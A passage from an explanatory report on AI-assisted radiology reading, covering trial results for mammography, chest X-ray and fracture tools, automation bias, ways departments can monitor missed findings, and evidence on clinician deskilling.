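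The gain in sensitivity reflects both more cancers found at screening and fewer found afterwards. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer afterwards. Chance may explain some of the difference of 65, but the rest were probably cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding these cancers early might save lives if they would have grown, but some might never have caused harm.

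If the AI group had had the same total number of cancers as the standard group (355), its 82 interval cancers would mean a sensitivity of about 77%, not 80.5%. That is still a little better than standard screening, and the AI group needed 44% less reading.

A larger German study, PRAIM, also found a higher detection rate with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom were screened with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software and may have used it more for some kinds of women than for others. The detection rate also excludes any cancers they missed.

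*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Hungary in which the software took a second look at mammograms after two people had read them. This order avoids most of the problem. As long as the two people search as carefully as before, *d0* equals *u0* and there is no loss to offset, so every extra cancer found is a net gain.

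These trials compare whole screening programmes, so they can't separate the cancers that radiologists found because the software marked them from those they overlooked because it didn't. Taib and colleagues may be right that readers find fewer of the cancers a tool misses, even if the programme as a whole does at least as well, as MASAI suggests.

### Chest X-rays: faster but no more accurate

Software has helped less with chest X-rays in realistic tests. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. They tested four commercial tools on 1,200 consecutive patients, so the mix of healthy and ill people was close to ordinary practice. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read every case five times, once without software and once with each tool, at least 14 days apart. They looked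 for five kinds of abnormality, including collapsed lung and lung nodules.

Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the tools consistently made them more accurate. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, some radiologists were less accurate with certain tools than alone because they reported more false alarms.

Some of the findings counted as false alarms may have been real disease. The researchers took the final clinical report as the correct answer, supplemented by CT scans where patients had them. If the original report had missed a small nodule and the patient had no CT, a radiologist who found the nodule with the software's help would have been marked wrong. The rise in confidence is still a concern because it came without a matching rise in accuracy.

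An older study, *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, found a small improvement when 12 doctors read 230 chest X-rays with a commercial tool. Their AUC rose from 0.861 without the tool to 0.886 with it. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

### Fractures that the software marked and the report left out

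*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' reports in Budapest from two weeks in November 2023, before they had access to BoneView, with reports from two weeks in February 2024, when they could choose whether to look at its result. A specialist in bone imaging decided which fractures were real, and the researchers later ran BoneView on the November X-rays as well.

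The published counts make it possible to fill in the terms of the break-even formula:

| | November, no access to AI | February, optional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures BoneView marked | 545 of 621 (87.8%) | 530 of 567 (93.5%) |
| Marked fractures in the radiologists' reports | 482 of 545 (88.4%) | 473 of 530 (89.2%) |
| Unmarked fractures in the radiologists' reports | 71 of 76 (93.4%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
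| All fractures in the radiologists' reports | 553 of 621 (89.0%) | 510 of 567 (89.9%) |

There is no sign here of the loss that Taib and colleagues found. In February, the radiologists reported all 37 fractures that BoneView missed. But BoneView barely helped them with the fractures it marked, and their reports left out 57 of those. BoneView alone found more fractures than the radiologists who had access to it.

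A reader who accepted all of BoneView's correct marks and kept all of their own correct findings would have found all 567 fractures. With the software, the radiologists found about 90%, hardly more than without it. To be perfect, a reader would also have to recognise BoneView's false marks, which is harder. The radiologists did raise fewer false alarms than the software.

The 57 missed fractures had less effect on patients than one might expect, because many patients had several fractures, and a report that left one out often mentioned another. The radiologists identified 95.1% of patients with at least one fracture and BoneView identified 95.6%, which is no real difference.

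Nobody recorded when the radiologists opened BoneView's result, so we don't know whether they rejected the 57 marks or never saw them. The two groups of X-rays also differed, since BoneView's own sensitivity was nearly six points higher in February. We can therefore infer little about the effect of access to the software from a one-point change in the radiologists' sensitivity.

Less experienced doctors may gain more. At a children's hospital in Leipzig, junior surgeons read X-rays outside office hours, with a fracture tool switched on every second day. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* that specialists corrected the diagnosis the next day in 15 of 262 cases (5.7%) with the tool and 35 of 405 (8.6%) without it. Those corrections changed the treatment in one case with the tool and eight without it. Neither difference was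 statistically significant, because the study was too small to confirm an effect of this size.

*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review by Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), also found that fracture tools moderately improved sensitivity across many studies, most of all for less experienced readers. The gains were most reliable for the hip and limbs. For ribs, more false alarms offset some of the benefit, and for spinal injuries the software often found fewer fractures than experts did.

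### Readers who ignore correct advice

Readers sometimes defer to wrong AI results, and they also reject or underuse correct ones. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, sometimes with the AI's probability on the screen and sometimes without it. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

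The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its results with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. The AI's help moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the patient's clinical history, however, cut their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is giving the AI too little weight. They modelled how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence, using odds (the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

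log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. For example, a radiologist may see a 20% chance of a finding, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's result should multiply those odds by eight, they become 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would estimate about 34% and would probably still call the finding absent.

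The second mistake, treating the AI's result as if it were independent of their own opinion, can explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. The two opinions overlap because they are based on the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads the AI to give a probability of 40%. A radiologist who has already examined that shadow and dismissed it should learn little from the 40%, but may still become more suspicious. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the worse readings, because radiologists would still move in the right direction, just not far enough.

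When the AI gave a finding a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Radiologists improved when the AI's prediction was confidently negative and got worse when it was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, it would be better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its result. That conclusion applies to one AI, built in 2019, that showed the probability of a finding but not its location on the image. The experiment also measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Under-reliance seems to be more general, though, since radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study also rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct results when they saw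 only a score.

### Which readers benefit

The average in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment hides large differences between radiologists. On the two main groups of findings, 48% improved and the rest did not. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings to try to predict who would benefit. They could not predict this from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or previous use of AI. Radiologists who did badly without AI didn't consistently gain more from it either.

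A radiologist who makes an unlucky mistake on an X-ray will probably do better on it the next time, with or without AI. If researchers measure skill and improvement on the same X-rays, weak readers will therefore appear to benefit even if the AI does nothing. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between skill and improvement when they deliberately used the same X-rays for both, but no significant link when they used separate ones.

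Whether the AI was right mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI was within 20 points of the experts. They got worse by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off, though such errors were very rare. Overestimates by the AI did more harm than underestimates of the same size. The reverse was true in the mammography experiments, but the result fits the lung-lesion experiment, in which radiologists already tended to report too much.

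In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) later reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists. On average, their accuracy across the 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Martin also looked at calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches how often they are right. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy.

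This makes sense, because readers who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to follow the software. But the differences are small. A radiologist whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more. The links were also not statistically significant in the smaller group of 140, so a department could not safely use them to decide who should have the software.

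Yu and colleagues' results can be consistent with the finding that wrong suggestions mislead beginners most. A beginner who follows the software more often will gain more from its correct suggestions but also lose more from its wrong ones, and these effects may cancel out. Which effect is larger depends on how often the software is wrong and on what the beginner would have found alone.

Readers' habits also change with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 CT scans. The study did not cover X-rays, but few studies have tracked so many readers in daily work. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, though some still rejected about half and others accepted nearly all.

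Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too coarse a measure to show whether radiologists were rejecting the right flags. The rejection rate would fall if they had learned when the AI was reliable, but also if they had stopped checking it so closely.

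## How can a department keep catching errors?

A department can change how each person reads with the software, and it can measure how many errors still get through. Researchers and professional bodies recommend many such changes but have tested few of them. Measuring the remaining errors is hard because a mistake made by both the reader and the software leaves no sign in the records.

### Giving an opinion before seeing the result

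A department can require readers to record an opinion before they see the software's result, so that they have to search the whole image themselves. Pesapane's team in Milan recommends this, according to AuntMinnieEurope, but it barely helped in the team's own experiment. The radiographers and students tested by Rainey and colleagues also answered first, and the software's wrong results still misled them.

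Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight had to enter their own answers before seeing the AI's result, and the others saw it straight away. On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Across all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

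Those who answered first then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They also wanted a colleague's opinion less often when they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group). Answering first seems to make people stick to their opinion, whether or not it is right.

Both groups took just over three minutes per image on average, so the extra step added no time. It may add time on complex scans. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung nodules in CT scans, found that reading time rose by 78 seconds per scan when radiologists saw the marks only after their own reading, and fell by 11 seconds when they saw them from the start. Neither change was statistically significant.

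The best results in practice come from the Swedish MASAI trial. Its readers looked at each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. This order may be one reason why interval cancers did not increase, but the trial didn't compare it with any other.

A draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* recommends that trainees interpret the image before they see any AI result. It therefore favours marks that the viewer can switch on and off over marks embedded permanently in a copy of the image. It also recommends that the AI analysis be ready before anyone starts reading. A department can follow both recommendations by hiding the result at first, but the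 draft recommends this only for trainees.

### Lowering the threshold

In the eye-tracking experiment, mammogram readers coped better with false marks than with cancers the tool had left unmarked. Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should choose thresholds with assisted reading in mind, and above all avoid misses. According to AuntMinnie, they also don't want the number of marks to rise, because more marks slow readers down. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds marks, so meeting both goals would take a more accurate tool.

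In the earlier fracture example, lowering the threshold reduced the tool's misses from 10 to 4 per 1,000 patients. If readers deferred to the tool as much as the mammogram readers did, they would miss about three fractures because of deference at the old threshold and about one at the new. The department would miss about two fewer fractures, but its readers would have 80 more false alarms to dismiss. This is only a forecast, because Taib and colleagues tested a single threshold.

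The best threshold may also depend on who is reading. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, suggests a highly sensitive setting for readers who seldom call an image abnormal, and a more specific one where false alarms are the greater concern. The researchers did not test either pairing. Their idea fits the lung-lesion experiment, in which radiologists already reported too many lesions, so a lower threshold could have made their readings worse.

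### Showing or withholding uncertain results

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists got worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, so a department might consider hiding uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to work with ordinary AI predictions or with a system that withheld the uncertain ones. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

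Passing uncertain cases to a specialist is probably safer than showing nothing. Vestre Viken does this with BoneView's "doubtful" results. However, the label doesn't help catch most of the fractures BoneView misses, because it draws no box around them.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends showing confidence scores to readers. It adds that only a long-term study could establish how the scores affect trainees.

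### Dividing the work

If a reader repeats the search the software has already done, the two can miss the same abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving most cases to only one of the two, which would avoid the repeated search. A milder approach is for the reader to start with what the software does not check. On a chest X-ray analysed by Lunit's tool, that would include misplaced catheters and bone lesions. The Royal College's draft would help, because it requires AI platforms to send a list of the abnormalities they looked for, with the sensitivity and specificity for each. The evidence for starting there is indirect and comes mainly from the Norwegian radiographers, who probably added most by knowing things that were not in the image.

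Dividing the work between staff and software can also delay urgent findings if staff assume the software will flag them. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College describes a hypothetical emergency department where software moves abnormal CT head scans to the top of the queue. A radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the software will flag it. The software is not approved for children and does not flag the scan, so the report comes several hours late.

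In the College's example, the department keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the queue. The College also suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist, whatever the software does. Before buying a tool, a department should get written confirmation from the supplier of which patients the tool suits. In research the College cites, it was unclear for 41% of devices whether they were suitable for children.

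### Reports filled in by AI

A structured report is a form with a line for each finding, where the reader selects a grade such as "mild" or "severe". Software can fill in the form first for the reader to correct. Each suggestion has its own line, so it is easier to check than a sentence in a prose draft.

Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tested such forms at University Hospital Aachen. Four beginners (two were medical students) and four trainee radiologists with two to four years' experience reported the same 35 chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. They first wrote free text, then filled in a blank form, and finally corrected a form that AI had filled in. Six experienced radiologists provided the reference answers. The researchers measured agreement with these answers on a scale where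 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Free text | Blank form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, beginners | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Agreement, more experienced readers | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Reporting time per X-ray, all readers | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time beginners' eyes rested on the X-ray | 28 seconds | 17 seconds | 9 seconds |
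| Time experienced readers' eyes rested on the X-ray | 8 seconds | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |

Most of the time saved came from the form, while the AI's suggestions made the reports more accurate. But the AI alone scored 0.81, and the readers' corrections lowered that to 0.71 overall. The researchers had introduced the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

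Beginners looked at the X-ray for about half as long when the AI had filled in the form, though the difference was not statistically significant. With either form, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to anything outside the heart and lungs, which the form did not ask about. The experimental form had no line for pneumothorax or bones, unlike the one the hospital uses. A department that adopts such a form should therefore expect readers to look mainly for what is on it.

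The session with AI always came last, so practice may have contributed to the gain. But accuracy had barely changed between the first two sessions, so practice is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Training on the tool's known errors

The Royal College wants staff to practise with incorrect AI results before they use a tool on patients, ideally in a simulation where they can override its mistakes. It also asks suppliers to explain where a tool tends to fail, such as on lung nodules near the middle of the chest. Pesapane's team proposes teaching with cases where the reader and the AI disagreed, and Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training. None of these publications tests whether trained readers catch more errors.

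Such a test would have to count how often readers reject correct results as well as wrong ones, because training could make them more suspicious and lead them to override more of both. Most overrides at Bærum already rejected a correct result, and in Aachen distrustful readers made good reports worse.

### Reading the negatives a second time

Another person can recheck the images in which the software found nothing, as Vestre Viken's radiologists do the next day. The second reader should preferably not see the software's result. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the software rather than a radiologist, but they recovered few of the missed cancers.

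In the fracture example, 730 of 1,000 patients have no mark, and ten of those 730 have a fracture. If the first reader finds four of the ten, a second reader must look at 726 images to find the other six, or 121 images for each fracture. In the group with few fractures, only one of the 883 unmarked images contains a missed fracture. A department that can't reread them all can reread a sample, which will catch only some of the missed fractures but let it estimate how common they are.

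### How performance changes after installation

A tool that did well in a local test can get worse when something around it changes. The Royal College describes a breast screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. The share of women the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly 50%. A new threshold for the upgraded system brought the rate back to the expected level.

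Updates to the AI can also change its results. In another of the College's examples, a department compared two versions of a lung nodule tool on the same CT scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. Their measurements differed enough to change the follow-up for about 20% of patients.

Staff will notice if the AI suddenly flags half of all women. They could more easily overlook an update that makes it miss more cancers, because it removes marks instead of adding them. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists may not notice such a change if they are used to good results. She recommends testing the tool regularly on a separate set of images that represents the hospital's own patients. A fixed set works well for comparing two versions of the AI, but measuring the effect of a new scanner requires new images.

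A department can't tell from the share of X-rays its tool marks alone whether the patients or the tool changed. For a year, the hospital in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* ran its fracture tool only at night and on weekends, and the tool marked fractures on 31.2% of X-rays. After the hospital extended it to all hours, the share fell to 23.3%. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% would produce this fall if the share of X-rays with a fracture dropped from 25% to 16%. The same fall would occur if that share stayed at 25% and the tool's sensitivity dropped to 63%. The first explanation is far more likely here, because the hospital had just added its daytime patients.

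The same study also found a fault in how results were delivered. They took eight minutes on average to arrive, and if someone already had the X-ray open, the marks did not appear until that person closed and reopened it. A doctor could easily mistake the unmarked image for a negative result.

The Royal College's guidance also tells departments to monitor people (whether everyone uses the tool as intended), process (whether it analyses all the relevant images and returns results promptly) and product (whether it is accurate). Each department should name someone responsible, list its tools with their current versions, and report harm or near misses both to the UK regulator and through the hospital's own system.

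### Errors that the reader and the software share

The College also recommends tracking how often readers and software disagree. Its example is an audit of a tool that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The department first runs the tool in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians, and compares those results with the radiologists' reports. An expert reviews the disagreements. The department then repeats the audit with the tool in live use.

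If the tool marks nothing on an X-ray and the radiologist reports it as clear, the audit counts it as a true negative and nobody checks it again. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax in each phase, before and after radiologists can see the tool's results, and the tool detects 83 of them each time. In the second phase, radiologists accept all 83 correct marks but find fewer of the 17 cases the tool misses than they did in the first.

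| | Shadow mode | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both the tool and the radiologist | 75 | 83 |
| Found only by the tool | 8 | 0 |
| Found only by the radiologist | 12 | 6 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 11 |
| Radiologists' true sensitivity | 87% | 89% |
| Tool's true sensitivity | 83% | 83% |
| Tool's sensitivity according to the audit | 83 of 95 (87%) | 83 of 89 (93%) |

In shadow mode, the audit gives a useful estimate of what the tool could add, which is 8 of the 95 known cases. In live use, the audit is misleading because the tool appears better the more readily radiologists defer to its misses. Disagreements fall from 20 to 6, although the tool has not changed and the misses that nobody knows about have more than doubled.

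The College suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% should trigger a review. A sharp fall may deserve one as well. *ESR Essentials*, a European guide to software that outlines organs and tumours, treats rising agreement with the AI as a possible sign of automation bias if people also spend less time on corrections. Better software would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to check the images.

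Override records are more informative if they include the reader's first opinion. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A department can then find cases in which a reader changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. These records won't reveal abnormalities that both the reader and the software missed.

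Records of when radiologists used the software can also be misleading. In the German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI's viewer to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of readings with and without AI would therefore have compared mostly healthy women with women whose images looked more suspicious.

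### How many negatives to reread

A department can find errors that the AI and the radiologist both made only by checking images that both called normal, either by rereading them or by following up the patients. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) addresses the same problem in software that searches health records. Its method is to decide how precise the estimates must be, then review the fewest negative cases that give that precision. The Royal College leaves the sample size to each department.

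The simplest calculation assumes that the rereading finds no misses. If a share *ε* of the tool-negative images contain a missed fracture, the chance that *n* randomly chosen images contain none is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The department wants this chance to be 5% or less, so that a clean sample is unlikely to be luck. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the resulting formula:

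n ≥ log(1/0.05) / log(1/(1 − ε))

The answer is close to 3 divided by *ε*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Rate of misses to rule out | Images to reread, with no misses found |
|---|---|
| 2% (1 in 50) | 149 |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 598 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |

To rule out a missed-fracture rate of 1%, a department must reread 299 X-rays that the tool marked negative and find no missed fractures. To allow for one missed fracture, it should plan to reread 473. Northwestern's radiologists took 189 seconds to report an X-ray without a draft. At that pace, 299 X-rays would take nearly 16 hours.

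The second reader should see neither the software's result nor the original report. The department can then compare the new reading with that report to see which of the software's misses the first reader caught. The second reader will also overlook some fractures. If they find only 80% of the fractures the software missed, the department needs 373 images instead of 299.

The right limit depends on how common fractures are among the patients. In the group with 200 fractures per 1,000 patients, the tool misses a fracture in 1.4% of its negatives, so a sample of 299 negatives would contain about four missed fractures. In the group with 20 fractures per 1,000, a limit of 1% would be far too loose. If the tool found 19 fractures and missed nine among the 883 negatives, about 1% of its negatives would be wrong, but its sensitivity would be only 68%. To check that fewer than one in 883 negatives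 is wrong, the department would have to reread 2,644 images.

Breast screening needs even larger samples. With one missed cancer per about 1,700 screens, a department would have to reread around 5,100 mammograms, and some of the missed cancers would not be visible on them. Counting interval cancers is more practical, though it takes years.

An AI tool's miss rate can also be higher for some body parts than its overall average. At Bærum, knees and lower legs made up 12% of examinations but half of BoneView's misses. A random sample of 299 examinations would include only about 36 of knees and lower legs, so it would make sense to sample those separately.

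### What American radiologists ask of a practice

In 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved guidance on AI that the College had written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The draft put to the council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers everything from choosing a tool to withdrawing it. The College does not intend it as a legal standard.

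Each practice should set up a group, including at least one doctor who works in imaging, to oversee its AI. Before testing a tool on its own images, the practice should agree on what performance is acceptable. The test images should come from a range of machines and vary in quality. Users need training at the start and again after each new version, and they should know when the software has analysed an image.

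After introducing the tool, the practice should continuously monitor its accuracy, including in different groups of patients, and log when users accept, reject or override its results. It should decide in advance who can switch the tool off. Reasons to consider switching it off include a marked drop in accuracy in children and a persistently high override rate in children. The section on monitoring includes no recommendation to reread a sample of negatives, and the suggested reasons to stop do not include an unusually low override rate.

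The guidance recommends that only a licensed doctor who could do the same work without AI use such a tool. A radiographer who sends a patient home after a negative result, as at Vestre Viken, would not qualify.

The guidance also calls for practices to compare their results with those of other practices through a registry such as Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology runs. According to the College's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI*, the registry collects the AI's results, anonymised patient details, technical information about each examination and data from the radiologist's report. A practice can track its own figures over time and compare them with national averages for the same use of AI.

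Comparing hospitals' figures in the registry could reveal a bad update at one hospital, because its figures would move away from the others'. The comparison is less likely to reveal findings that both the AI and the radiologist miss, since these would appear in neither the AI's result nor the report. The registry's current uses include pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs and misplaced tubes, but not fractures of the arms and legs or cancer on mammograms.

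## Do readers lose the skill they need to check the software?

Rereading negatives and reviewing disagreements work only if readers can still interpret an X-ray without the software. The direct evidence that regular AI use weakens this skill comes from colonoscopy and CT scans, and the weakening may be temporary.

*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability they already had, from never-skilling, in which trainees skip the fundamentals. Radiographers who take on new judgements without training are a different case, because their job has grown without their necessarily losing any skill. Evidence for deskilling is limited, and there is even less for never-skilling. The evidence on radiographers consists mostly of their own accounts.

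### Experienced doctors working without AI again

The most cited study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

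The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), a commentary in the same journal called the drop the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

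During a colonoscopy, the doctor steers the camera and can miss a growth by never bringing it into view, whereas a radiologist has the whole image on the screen.

There are also reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing a different mix of patients. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the doctors always knew when the AI was off.

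Detection was also lower than expected with the AI switched on. In the same three months, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI should have made up for at least some of it. In earlier trials, it raised detection by about eight percentage points. A change in the patients or the workload could explain why detection was low both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse.

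Two later studies help show whether such a fall lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

The closest study in radiology, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, covers three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules on chest CT scans. They stopped using it and reread 980 scans they had reported before they started using AI. Three months later, still without AI, they read the same scans again.

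| Readers and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors, growths of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced Norwegian doctors, growths of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Radiologists, any nodule on chest CT | 37.8% | Not measured | 26.5% at first, 43.2% three months later |

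The Norwegian doctors' performance did not change significantly after they stopped using the AI. For the experienced group, however, the data are also compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any effect on them would have been stronger.

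The CT study fits that explanation, but nobody established which nodules were real, so reporting fewer could mean more misses or fewer false alarms. Most of the change involved nodules no larger than 5 mm. The original reports came from routine work, while the rereadings used the images alone. That difference could explain the initial drop but not the later rise, since both rereadings took place under the same conditions. The rise may be partly because the scans were being read for a third time.

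Radiologists whose performance recovers within three months probably never lost the skill. They may have fallen into the habit of searching less thoroughly, which a department could correct more easily than a real loss of ability.

Sánchez found no direct study of skill loss apart from the Polish study in a search that ended in August 2026. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy said that after adopting AI they became less sharp at planning by hand and at checking plans, but these are impressions, not test results.

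Aviation has a longer record with automation than radiology does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Readers need much the same ability to check an AI result.

### Trainees who become more confident without looking again

Residents (trainee radiologists) who get used to AI early may never become good at reading without it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten residents to read 112 mammography examinations without AI. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images with their earlier answers and the result from BreastView, a tool from the maker of BoneView. They could change the BI-RADS category they had assigned, their confidence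 rating on a scale from 1 to 5, or both.

The residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 429 (19.2%), raising it in 372 of those. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and they attributed 83.4% of these changes to trust in the AI and 5.5% to a finding they had overlooked. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

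The residents clearly improved on one measure in the second reading. They recognised 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, up from 72.0%, without raising more false alarms. No group read the images twice without AI, so some of this improvement, and some of the confidence, may come from seeing them again.

BreastView analysed only the ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis images, which show the breast in thin slices. Even so, when BreastView found nothing and the residents changed the category, they lowered it in 67 of 79 cases.

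Some rise in confidence is reasonable, since two readers who agree are more likely to be right than one. How much more likely depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a resident answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the software answers 90 correctly:

| | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Their errors are unrelated | 74 | 72 (97%) |
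| The software errs only where the resident also errs | 90 | 80 (89%) |

The resident can't tell from the agreement alone which row applies. Another look at the image might expose a shared mistake, but a resident who already feels more confident is less likely to take one. Doubt also prompts trainees to ask a supervisor. In the experiment, residents changed something in 76.7% of their least confident readings and only 5.3% of their most confident ones. They could probably learn most from the uncertain cases.

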